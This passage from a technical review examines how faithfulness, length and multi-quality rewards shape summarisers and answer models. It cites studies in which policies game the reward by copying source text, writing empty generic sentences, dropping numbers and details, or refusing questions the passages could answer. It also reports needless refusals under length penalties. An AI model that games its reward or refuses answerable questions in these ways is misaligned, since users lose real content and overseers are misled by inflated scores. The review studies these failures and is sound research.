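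The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. None of the tests involved summarisation. A summariser is given the facts in the source text, so worse recall of trivia would matter less, but dropping the source's hedges would still make a summary unfaithful.

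A length penalty can also leave a policy too cautious. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, who used PPO with a length penalty on three models. GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was needless refusals. The penalty's side effect may therefore depend on which other features the reward model scores highly.

### Why a fixed test set can't show that a correction worked

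Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a set can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature.

Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured on a standard scale, although only quality matters. If a developer removes the length term and the three features are unrelated in the test set, the correlation between score and quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so the correction appears to work.

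In the outputs of the model being trained, however, the features may be related. If they follow bell curves, and confidence and quality are unrelated to each other, removing the length term changes the best possible policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation of length with confidence in the starting model's outputs, $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation of length with quality, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The table applies these formulas to four starting models, with $\beta = 1$.

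| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | What the correction did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Removed the bias |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improved quality but also raised confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Moved the bias to confidence and lowered quality |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Removed useful information |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test score is the same in each. Only the starting model differs. The third row resembles the TriviaQA experiment, in which shorter answers were more confident and less accurate.

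Length is also related to other features of real outputs. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors, according to other users, were in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour responses that tell people what they want to hear. In the TriviaQA experiment, however, the model gave in to a user's objections about as often with the penalty as without it.

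A developer can tell the four cases apart by optimising against the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing the outputs for accuracy, confidence and any other feature of concern. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind, and none reported all the necessary measurements. The test can't detect a bias that has moved to a feature nobody measured.

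### Asking for a short answer

Asking for brevity in the prompt requires no training, but it can also make models less accurate. In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, evaluated 17 language models on questions in English, French and Spanish. Some questions came from reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Others came from satirical articles or misleading forum posts, and answering those directly would mean repeating something false.

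The researchers gave each model either neutral instructions or instructions to be brief, using several wordings of each. Three language models then judged the answers by majority vote. Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The Decoder reported large drops for Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, but little change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced many of these models.

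One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. The sample wrong answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the result to brief answers having less room to explain why a question is misleading. But a correction can fit in seven words, such as "No country has announced such a plan." Asking for a few words may also make the question look like a quiz, so the model names a country. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

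The models in *Phare* had to rely on memory and decide whether the question made sense. A summariser works from a supplied document, so it can check each claim against the source and usually leave out a claim that doesn't fit. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much less faithful a shorter summary would be.

The two tasks are more alike when the source corrects a false claim. Suppose a fact-checking article explains that a widely shared video of a flooded airport is seven years old. The summary "Video shows airport flooded" repeats the claim without the correction. A faithful summary, such as "Flooded-airport video is seven years old", needs a few more words. Interviews and court reports pose the same problem when one person makes a claim and another rejects it.

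### How much content readers want per word

A summariser can also use the same number of words to convey more. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Sparse to Dense* with a new method called Chain of Density. They had GPT-4 write a summary that gave few specific details of a news article, then rewrite it several times. Each rewrite had to add one to three people, places or other entities missing from the previous version, without getting longer. To make room, GPT-4 had to remove filler and combine points.

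In a study of 100 news articles, people preferred summaries with more entities per word than those GPT-4 wrote from an ordinary prompt. They liked a density close to that of human-written summaries. Beyond that point, the researchers found that adding information made summaries less readable.

So at least some of GPT-4's ordinary summaries could have been shortened without removing much content. But entities per word is an incomplete measure of content. A rewrite could add a minister's name and a city while dropping "may" or "in this sample", and its density would go up. The readers also chose the summaries they liked, so their choices don't show whether the denser versions were more faithful.

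### Fewer errors per summary or fewer errors per claim

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) compared length-limited and unrestricted Arabic summaries, using language models as judges. They report that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%.

A fall of that size could occur just because shorter summaries make fewer claims. In the earlier example, where each claim has a 97% chance of being right, cutting summaries from 15 claims to 10 lowers the share with an error from 37% to 26%, a relative fall of 28%, even though each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. To find out whether a length limit makes the claims themselves more accurate, researchers would also have to report errors per claim.

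Evaluators would also have to check which claims the shorter summaries leave out. The reader loses little if a length limit removes mostly background, but a summary that omits the main finding or an important exception may be worse even if it has fewer errors.

### Errors near the end of a long output

Length limits could also help if models make more mistakes the further they get into a summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) divided summaries into fifths and scored the faithfulness of each fifth. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B's shorter summaries of Wikipedia articles. The paper also tested longer summaries.

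| Length of source | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The last fifth was the least faithful in all three cases. It scored almost 13 points below the average of the other four fifths with the longest sources, and about 3 points below with the shortest sources. The model dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

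Cutting off the end of a summary would not help much. For the 8,000-token sources, removing the last fifth of the summary raises the average score only from 0.73 to 0.76, and it also removes any accurate information in that part. Asking for a shorter summary might not help either, because the score also drops at the end of the shorter of the two kinds of summary the researchers tested.

A similar pattern appears when models answer several questions from memory. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters for five related facts in one response. On average, the models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%. Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the same questions one at a time.

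The models tended to make more errors after earlier errors. The next answer was right only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, compared with 57% after four right answers in a row. One mistake may lead to another, but the models are also more accurate on some topics than others, which would produce the same pattern.

This suggests that asking a summariser for several short summaries could be safer than asking for one long one. The experiment did not test this, because its models had no source to consult. Separate summaries could also lose connections between parts of a document.

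### When a cut removes an error, creates one or leaves a gap

Suppose a council report says that journey times on two bus routes fell by 8% after a new bus lane opened, that the end of nearby roadworks may explain some of the fall, and that the lane cost £2 million more than planned. A summary includes all of this but also says that residents welcomed the change, which the report does not mention. An editor could shorten this summary in several ways.

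| Cut | Effect on the summary |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim about residents | Removes an error |
| Replace the account of journey times with "the bus lane cut journey times by 8%" | Creates an error, because the report doesn't give the lane all the credit or claim an effect on every route |
| Delete the extra cost | Leaves every remaining claim as faithful as before, but lowers coverage |
| Delete a sentence that repeats the 8% figure | Saves words without losing information |

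Shortening a summary removes errors when it cuts unsupported claims, but introduces them when it cuts conditions or merges separate points. A summariser can also avoid a possible error by leaving out a difficult claim, which makes the summary less complete. Rewarding faithfulness can also encourage such omissions, because a claim that isn't in the summary can't be marked as unsupported.

The balance between removed and added errors can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a shorter version deletes $k$ claims, each with probability $e$ of being wrong, and compresses $m$ others. If compression introduces an error into each of those with probability $d$, the total number of errors falls on average only if

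$$k\,e > m\,d$$

Suppose each claim in a 15-claim summary has a 3% chance of being wrong. Cutting five claims then removes 0.15 errors on average. If the writer also compresses the remaining ten, and each has a 2% chance of gaining an error, compression adds 0.20 errors on average, so the shorter summary would contain more errors than the longer one. The two effects balance when each compressed claim has a 1.5% chance of gaining an error.

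If the writer deletes five of fifteen claims and leaves the rest unchanged, the shorter summary has fewer errors on average. But about 4.85 of the five deleted claims were true, and whether losing them matters depends on which claims they were and what the reader needs. Leaving out the extra £2 million is harmless for a passenger who wants to know if the bus is faster, but serious for a councillor deciding whether to build another lane.

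## What summarisers learn when faithfulness is the reward

A support checker scores only the claims that a summary makes, so a summariser trained for faithfulness loses no reward by leaving out the bus lane's extra £2 million. The checker might also accept a sentence copied from the council's report, a statement too vague to be wrong, such as "the council has looked into a bus lane", or a reply that the report doesn't contain enough information. These are easy to produce, but they may not help a councillor decide about the next lane.

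Turning a checker into a reward takes little work. The developer replaces the reward model's score with the checker's estimate of whether the source supports the summary, or of the share of its sentences that are supported, and leaves the rest of training unchanged. This requires no preference labels or reference summaries. The policy no longer learns labellers' preference for longer summaries, but it can now exploit the checker's mistakes and anything the checker doesn't measure.

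### Faithfulness gained by copying

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) observed in *FEQA* that summarisers made more factual errors the more they reworded the source, while systems that copied whole sentences were largely faithful. A new training method can therefore appear to improve faithfulness when it has only increased copying.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues' *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) proposed comparing systems that copy the same amount from their sources. One task was to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The researchers sorted the training headlines by overlap, the share of a headline's words that also appear in the article, and trained a separate copy of the language model BART on each quarter of the data. Annotators judged the faithfulness of the four models' headlines for 200 articles. The model trained on the quarter with the least overlap took 50% of its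 words from the article, and 72% of the judgements of its headlines were "faithful". For the model trained on the quarter with the most overlap, the figures were 87% and 89%.

The four models form a curve that shows how much faithfulness a summariser can achieve by copying alone. The table compares other systems with that curve, which is drawn as straight lines between its points.

| System | Overlap with the article | Judged faithful | Curve at the same overlap | Difference (points) |
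|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training on checked words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation ignores the training examples that the model predicts least well. A second method trains only on the words of each reference summary that an automatic checker judges factual. Both produced more faithful summaries than ordinary BART, but neither improved on the trade-off curve between faithfulness and copying. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from copying more of the source text.

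The results on headlines support a weaker conclusion. Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points and overlap by 3.4, but along the curve, that much extra overlap raises faithfulness by only about 0.6 points. Ordinary BART was well below the curve, so training on examples with similar overlap may help for some reason other than increased overlap. With 200 headlines per system, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, training on checked words did score above the curve.

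The selector takes the four models' headlines and picks the most reworded one that a trained checker judges faithful. Its picks copied less than ordinary BART's headlines and were slightly more faithful. When the researchers used human judgements to choose instead, 98% of the judgements were "faithful" at an overlap of 64%. So at least one of the four models had usually written a faithful headline, and the difficulty was recognising it.

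Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much a model copied without training separate models. As the model generated each summary, they rewarded or penalised it according to the length of the fragments it took from the source. They collected 10,200 human judgements of the resulting summaries and drew a trend line of factuality against rewording. One of their scores, F@50, compares systems at a fixed level of rewording. Another adjusts a system's factuality for how much it rewords, and works even for systems whose text generation the evaluator can't alter.

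### Training against an entailment classifier

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarisers directly against a checker. They used an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters and the reward

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(x \text{ entails } y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

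where $x$ is the article, $y$ is the summary and the second term is the KL penalty. The logarithm makes confident rejections expensive. Before multiplication by $1-\alpha$, it is −0.11 for a summary with a 90% chance of entailment and −2.30 for one with a 10% chance.

The experiments mainly used XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. That sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article, so a model trained to imitate it learns to add unsupported details. The next table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter summarisers. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per system, answering yes or no to each question. The percentages from these ratings have margins of error of about five points.

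| Summariser | Classifier accepts | Average tokens | People: faithful | People: conveys what matters | People: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Imitation of accepted summaries only | 74.5% | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
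| XSum's reference summaries | | | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

These results are better than the risk of shortcuts would suggest. With the weaker KL penalty, people rated twice as many summaries faithful, and the shorter summaries also more often conveyed the important points. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose only from 69% to 75%, and the copied fragments stayed about one word long on average, so the policy was not copying whole phrases.

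The starting model helps explain the success. People judged nearly three quarters of its summaries unfaithful, so it had many unsupported details to remove. Raters may also have counted these details as wasted words, which would explain why conciseness rose almost in step with faithfulness. A summariser with fewer errors would have less to gain from cutting.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases from the α = 0.2 run in which the classifier changed its verdict on a summary during training, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific description with a broader one. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became two who had "returned to Earth". In another case, a summary about two people arrested after a boy's death no longer mentioned that they were suspected of manslaughter. The later version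 also gave the boy's age as four instead of three, and the classifier accepted it.

The classifier also missed most of the errors that remained after training. With the weaker penalty, it rejected about 5% of the summaries, while people judged 43% unfaithful. Further training could do little about the errors it missed, because the policy already received a good score for those summaries. The researchers inspected 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found that 28 contained a small unsupported addition, such as a name, number or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job.

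On TL;DR, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of summaries from the model trained by imitation. The entailment reward raised this to 99.4% and shortened the average summary slightly, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. The policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences averaged 37.1 tokens, and the classifier accepted 94.6% of its summaries. Training on human preferences made summaries longer but not noticeably more faithful by this measure. A separate question-based checker gave similar results, with scores of 74.3 for imitation, 77.6 for the entailment reward and 74.2 for human preferences.

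### Shorter summaries without the numbers

The same reward worked badly with a smaller policy. When Roit and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Summaries from the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models stayed close to their original length under the same settings. The researchers suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a low probability, so the KL penalty discourages them more strongly.

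Size doesn't guarantee protection, however. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a 770-million-parameter policy on XSum against entailment models, and its summaries quickly became shorter, with numbers making up a smaller share of their tokens. Numbers are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out. The run they plot used a KL coefficient of 0.03. Dividing the formula above by $1-\alpha$ gives equivalent coefficients of 0.25 and 0.11 for Roit and colleagues' two versions, so if the two teams' rewards are on similar scales, the penalty was probably much weaker in Eisenstein and colleagues' run.

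Averaging five entailment models did not prevent the change, because all five gave higher scores to short summaries without numbers. The same team's TL;DR ensembles had led to the opposite error, with summaries twice as long.

### Why copying raises the reward

The most detailed recent study concerns question answering over retrieved passages rather than summarisation. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to write long answers from passages supplied with each question. Their basic reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model classified as supported.

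They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall inside exact matches of five or more words with the passages. They call every other sentence authored. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are authored, and the checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied ones and $s_a$ of the authored ones. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n}$$

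Writing $p = n_c/n$ for the copied share gives

$$R = p\,s_c + (1-p)\,s_a = s_a + p\,(s_c - s_a)$$

As long as the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than sentences the policy writes itself, each sentence the policy copies instead of writing raises the expected reward, even if its own sentences become no more reliable.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. The checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones, so $s_a = 0.847$ and $s_c = 0.958$. An answer with a quarter of its sentences copied has an expected reward of

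$$0.847 + 0.25 \times 0.111 = 0.875$$

If the policy copies three quarters of its sentences, the expected reward is 0.930. To earn as much while copying only a quarter, it would have to cut the rejection rate of its own sentences from 15.3% to 7.9%, which is much harder to learn than copying. The incentive to copy is larger on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, where the checker rejected 23.9% of authored sentences and 3.0% of copied ones. There, copying three quarters instead of a quarter raises the expected reward from 0.813 to 0.918.

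Checkers tend to favour copied text, partly because of a fault in the checker and partly because copying reduces unsupported claims. In a separate collection of 131,087 sentences with human labels, people marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. But a policy can learn to copy without learning to state anything accurately in its own words, and the answer may get worse in other ways.

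### From 74 words to 14

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested the resulting models on ASQA. "Words copied" is the share of a response's words that fall inside exact matches with the passages. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Exact match" is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the response.

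| Training | Reward | Exact match | Average words | Words copied | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
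| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum, but the answers lost much of their content. After training, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15% before. The prompt instructed the model to answer in its own words, but the reward didn't depend on whether it did.

Copying can't account for the whole increase. At the original model's support rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score 95.8, but the trained policy reached 98.9. The policy must also have been producing sentences that the checker was more likely to accept. A 14-word answer is probably a single sentence, which leaves less room for a doubtful claim.

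Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut, which was to write very short, generic sentences. Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8, while the share of its words that were copied fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its answers averaged fewer than eight words, and the most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Because copying also fell, a developer who monitored only that measure would have concluded that the model had improved.

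### What the penalties did

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying close to its original level, but training raised the reward in other ways. Answers became a fifth shorter, empty sentences became more common, and refusals more than doubled.

The penalty can't remove the incentive to copy, because the best possible policy weights each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. If a fully copied answer scores 0.958 and a fully authored one 0.847, then at the $\beta = 0.04$ used in training, the odds of the copied answer over the authored one rise by a factor of $e^{0.111/0.04}$, or about 16. A larger $\beta$ would shrink that factor, but it would weaken the incentive for real improvements just as much.

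The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the average gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that copying would no longer raise the reward on average. Copying fell to 11.8%, and the policy declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. With that many refusals, the average reward could reach 92.0 only if the refusals scored at least 0.88 on average. The checker evidently accepted most statements that the passages didn't contain the answer.

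Many of those refusals were wrong. Across all models and datasets, the policies trained with the copy penalty refused 3,821 times, and a judge found that in 47% of those cases the passages at least partly answered the question.

Balancing the training data didn't solve the problem either. In the last row of the table, the two answers in each DPO pair contained almost the same amount of copying, so the labels did little to reward copying directly. The policy still copied more than before, perhaps because the better-supported answers also stayed closer to the passages in ways that the five-word test misses. Even among authored sentences, the checker marked 91% of the third that were closest to the passages as supported, compared with 75% of the third that were furthest from them.

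### Giving credit to individual sentences

GRPO makes it harder to correct this behaviour because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so the reward for a good answer applies to every sentence in it. Among the untrained models' sentences whose likelihood GRPO would change, Pham and colleagues calculated that it would make 72% of the copied ones, 76% of the supported authored ones and 59% of the empty ones more likely.

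Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests: it is authored, the checker would not accept it from the question alone, and the passages support it. The size of the credit depends on the checker's probability $g$ that the passages support the sentence:

$$r = \max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\log g}{\log 0.5}\right\}$$

A sentence gets no credit when $g$ is at the threshold of 0.5, 0.26 when $g$ is 0.6, and 0.85 when $g$ is 0.9. A copied or empty sentence gets zero regardless of $g$. The method then subtracts the mean from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over all sentences in all the answers sampled for that question.

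Suppose the model samples two answers of three sentences each. Both have two supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The other sentence is copied in the first answer, and in the second it is one that the passages don't support. The checker is certain about every supported sentence, and none is empty.

| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Credit | Advantage under sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|
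| First answer, copied | +1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |
| First answer, two authored and supported | +1.00 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, two authored and supported | −1.00 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, authored and unsupported | −1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences in the second answer less likely, because that answer also contains an unsupported sentence. It also rewards omission, since the second answer would score as well as the first if the unsupported sentence were deleted. Sentence credit makes all four good sentences more likely. A sentence that fails a test earns zero credit, which is the minimum, so its advantage can never be positive.

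The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over five question-answering datasets, three of which Pham and colleagues kept out of training. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged which authored sentences were unsupported. The "simple sentence reward" also scores sentences separately, but it gives full credit to any supported sentence, whether or not it was copied.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Average words | Refusals |
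|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Simple sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the policy hardly answered anything. Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate and added supported sentences in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The median error rate fell by 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. The simple sentence reward increased copying in every combination, so scoring sentences separately is not enough without the copy test. Removing the test for empty sentences raised the error rate on one of the unseen datasets from 3.7% to 7.5%.

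Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge did. They checked one authored sentence from each model for each of 250 ELI5 questions and judged 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, against 24.8% after training. That is a relative fall of 25%, compared with 38% when calculated from the automatic judge's figures for the same model and dataset.

The gain in faithfulness didn't clearly make answers better overall. When two language models judged whole answers, the models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit won 51% and 49% of comparisons with the originals. People preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Every other method did worse with the two language-model judges. GRPO with a KL penalty earned the highest average faithfulness reward, 92.7 against 90.6 for Authored-Sentence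 Credit, but won only about 43% of its comparisons with the original models, so a developer choosing between the two by reward would pick the method that did worse with the judges.

### Limits of sentence credit

Authored-Sentence Credit discourages refusals even when refusing is right. When the passages lacked the answer and the original model correctly declined, the trained models usually answered anyway. The judge preferred the refusals, and the trained models won only 32% of 181 comparisons on these questions.

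The copy test detects only matching words, so a policy could replace every fourth word with a synonym and still get credit. Pham and colleagues found fewer such near-copies than in the original models' answers in 17 of the 20 combinations, but longer training might change that. The support test also misses any error that its underlying checker misses. If the checker accepts "the drug lowers blood pressure" as a summary of one small trial, the policy gets credit for overgeneralising.

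That last weakness matters more once the policy has to reword sentences instead of copying them, because rewording can drop hedges such as "may" and "in this sample". The study didn't count lost hedges.

Nobody has tested the method on summaries, and it would need changes. Its test for empty sentences uses a question, which a summariser usually doesn't have, although the document's title might work instead. The method also doesn't limit the number of sentences. Each additional supported sentence can earn credit, however minor its content, and most of the trained models wrote longer answers. A summariser trained this way could again learn to write overly long summaries, this time by adding minor but supported details.

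### Where the source's wording matters

One argument for copying is that readers often want it. In a contract or a set of dosing instructions, a small change of wording can change the meaning. Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice, provided that no rent is overdue." The summary "Tenants can leave with two months' notice" changes 60 days to two months, drops the requirement that notice be written and omits the condition about rent. A checker might accept it, and a tenant who relied on it could lose money. Copying the sentence avoids all three errors. Human annotators found errors in only 1.9% of copied sentences, which supports this argument.

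Pham and colleagues partly accept the point, saying that an ordinary faithfulness reward already provides verbatim quotation where an application prefers it. Their own results make that doubtful. Plain GRPO taught Qwen to quote, but its 14-word answers contained far fewer of the requested facts. A reward for support alone gives the policy no reason to choose the right passage or to quote enough of it. If the summariser copied the lease only as far as "written notice", every word would come from the source, but the tenant would still not know about the rent.

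Copying also has drawbacks for readers. Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 study of search engines that write answers, in which Liu, Zhang and Liang found that answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to people. A short summary also can't quote every important clause of a long contract in full.

Sentence credit has the opposite problem. A summariser might write, "A tenant with no overdue rent can end the lease on 60 days' written notice." This is accurate, complete and slightly shorter than the clause. But eight of its 15 words, from "end" to "notice", match the lease word for word, so the rule counts the sentence as copied and gives it zero credit, the same as an invented one. The policy would have to change the legally important words to get any credit.

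For legal or medical summaries, a developer could exempt short passages in quotation marks from the copy test and separately check that each quotation includes its conditions. The exemption would be simple to program, but checking the conditions would be harder because a support checker can't detect what a quotation leaves out.

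## Whether training on several qualities at once avoids the trade-off

A reward for faithfulness alone gives a summariser no reason to mention the bus lane's extra £2 million. The obvious remedy is to score faithfulness, coverage and conciseness separately and reward a combination of them, usually a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_F\,F(x,y) + w_C\,C(x,y) + w_B\,B(x,y)$$

Here $F$, $C$ and $B$ are the scores for faithfulness, coverage and conciseness, each between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1.

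Suppose the council's report contains five key facts: the 8% fall in journey times, the roadworks that may explain some of it, the extra cost, delays to shop deliveries, and a June vote on a second lane. Summary A covers the first two facts in two sentences. Summary B repeats those sentences, covers the other three facts in two more, and adds an unsupported fifth sentence saying that residents welcomed the change. The table shows both summaries' scores under FineSurE's definitions.

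| | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Reward with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Summary B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The weights determine how much gain in one quality offsets a loss in another. Under the second set, each key fact adds 0.08 points and the false sentence subtracts 0.12, so two extra facts outweigh it. In a summary of ten sentences, the same false sentence would subtract only 0.06.

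A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose three summaries score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for coverage, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for conciseness. With any weights that sum to 1, the middle summary gets 0.5, while at least one of the others gets 0.55 or more. Multiplying the scores would favour the middle summary, which would get 0.25 against 0.18 for each of the others. Pham and colleagues' sentence credit works this way, because a sentence that fails any one test gets no credit.

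### Moving along the trade-off or past it

A training method can raise scores on every quality without avoiding the trade-off. If a summariser pads its summaries, cutting the padding can improve every score before further gains in one quality start to lower another.

To test whether training on several qualities avoids the trade-off, researchers could ask the original summariser for summaries of several lengths and plot their faithfulness against their coverage. The curve shows what the model can do without further training. If the newly trained model falls on the curve, a user could have got the same result by asking the original for a different length. If it lies above the curve, its summaries are more faithful at the same coverage. The comparison is convincing only if the two models' summaries are equally long, the scorer played no part in the training, and people agree with the scores.

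### Three scores for summaries

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, ran the most direct test on summaries. They had 13 language models summarise 14,000 documents from seven datasets, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. Llama 3 models then scored about 125,000 of the summaries in four ways:

- the 8-billion-parameter model gave one overall score from 1 to 5
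- the 70-billion-parameter model gave one overall score from 1 to 5
- the larger model gave separate 1-to-5 scores for faithfulness, coverage and conciseness
- the larger model checked individual sentences and key facts with FineSurE, which produces a percentage for each quality

For each scoring method, the researchers built 92,000 pairs, each with a good summary and a clearly worse one. If a method used three scores, they averaged them with equal weights. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs with DPO. Three annotators per task assessed each model's summaries of 70 documents.

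| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Trained on one score from the 8B model | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| Trained on one score from the 70B model | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Trained on three 1-to-5 scores | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Trained on three percentages | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

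Training on the three percentages improved all three qualities, and the small model overtook one almost nine times its size. Three 1-to-5 scores, however, did no better overall than one score from the same model. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pairs. The 1-to-5 scores nearly always favoured recent language models over older systems such as BART. The older systems wrote 81% of the rejected summaries with three 1-to-5 scores but only 31% with percentages, so with percentages the policy was trained on more comparisons between good and bad summaries by similar models.

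The improvement also appears with a different scorer. The main automatic evaluation, which used the same FineSurE method as the training feedback, showed gains of 6.7 percentage points in faithfulness, 3.1 in coverage and 20.9 in conciseness. With GPT-4o as the scorer, the gains were 3.7, 4.1 and 19.9 points.

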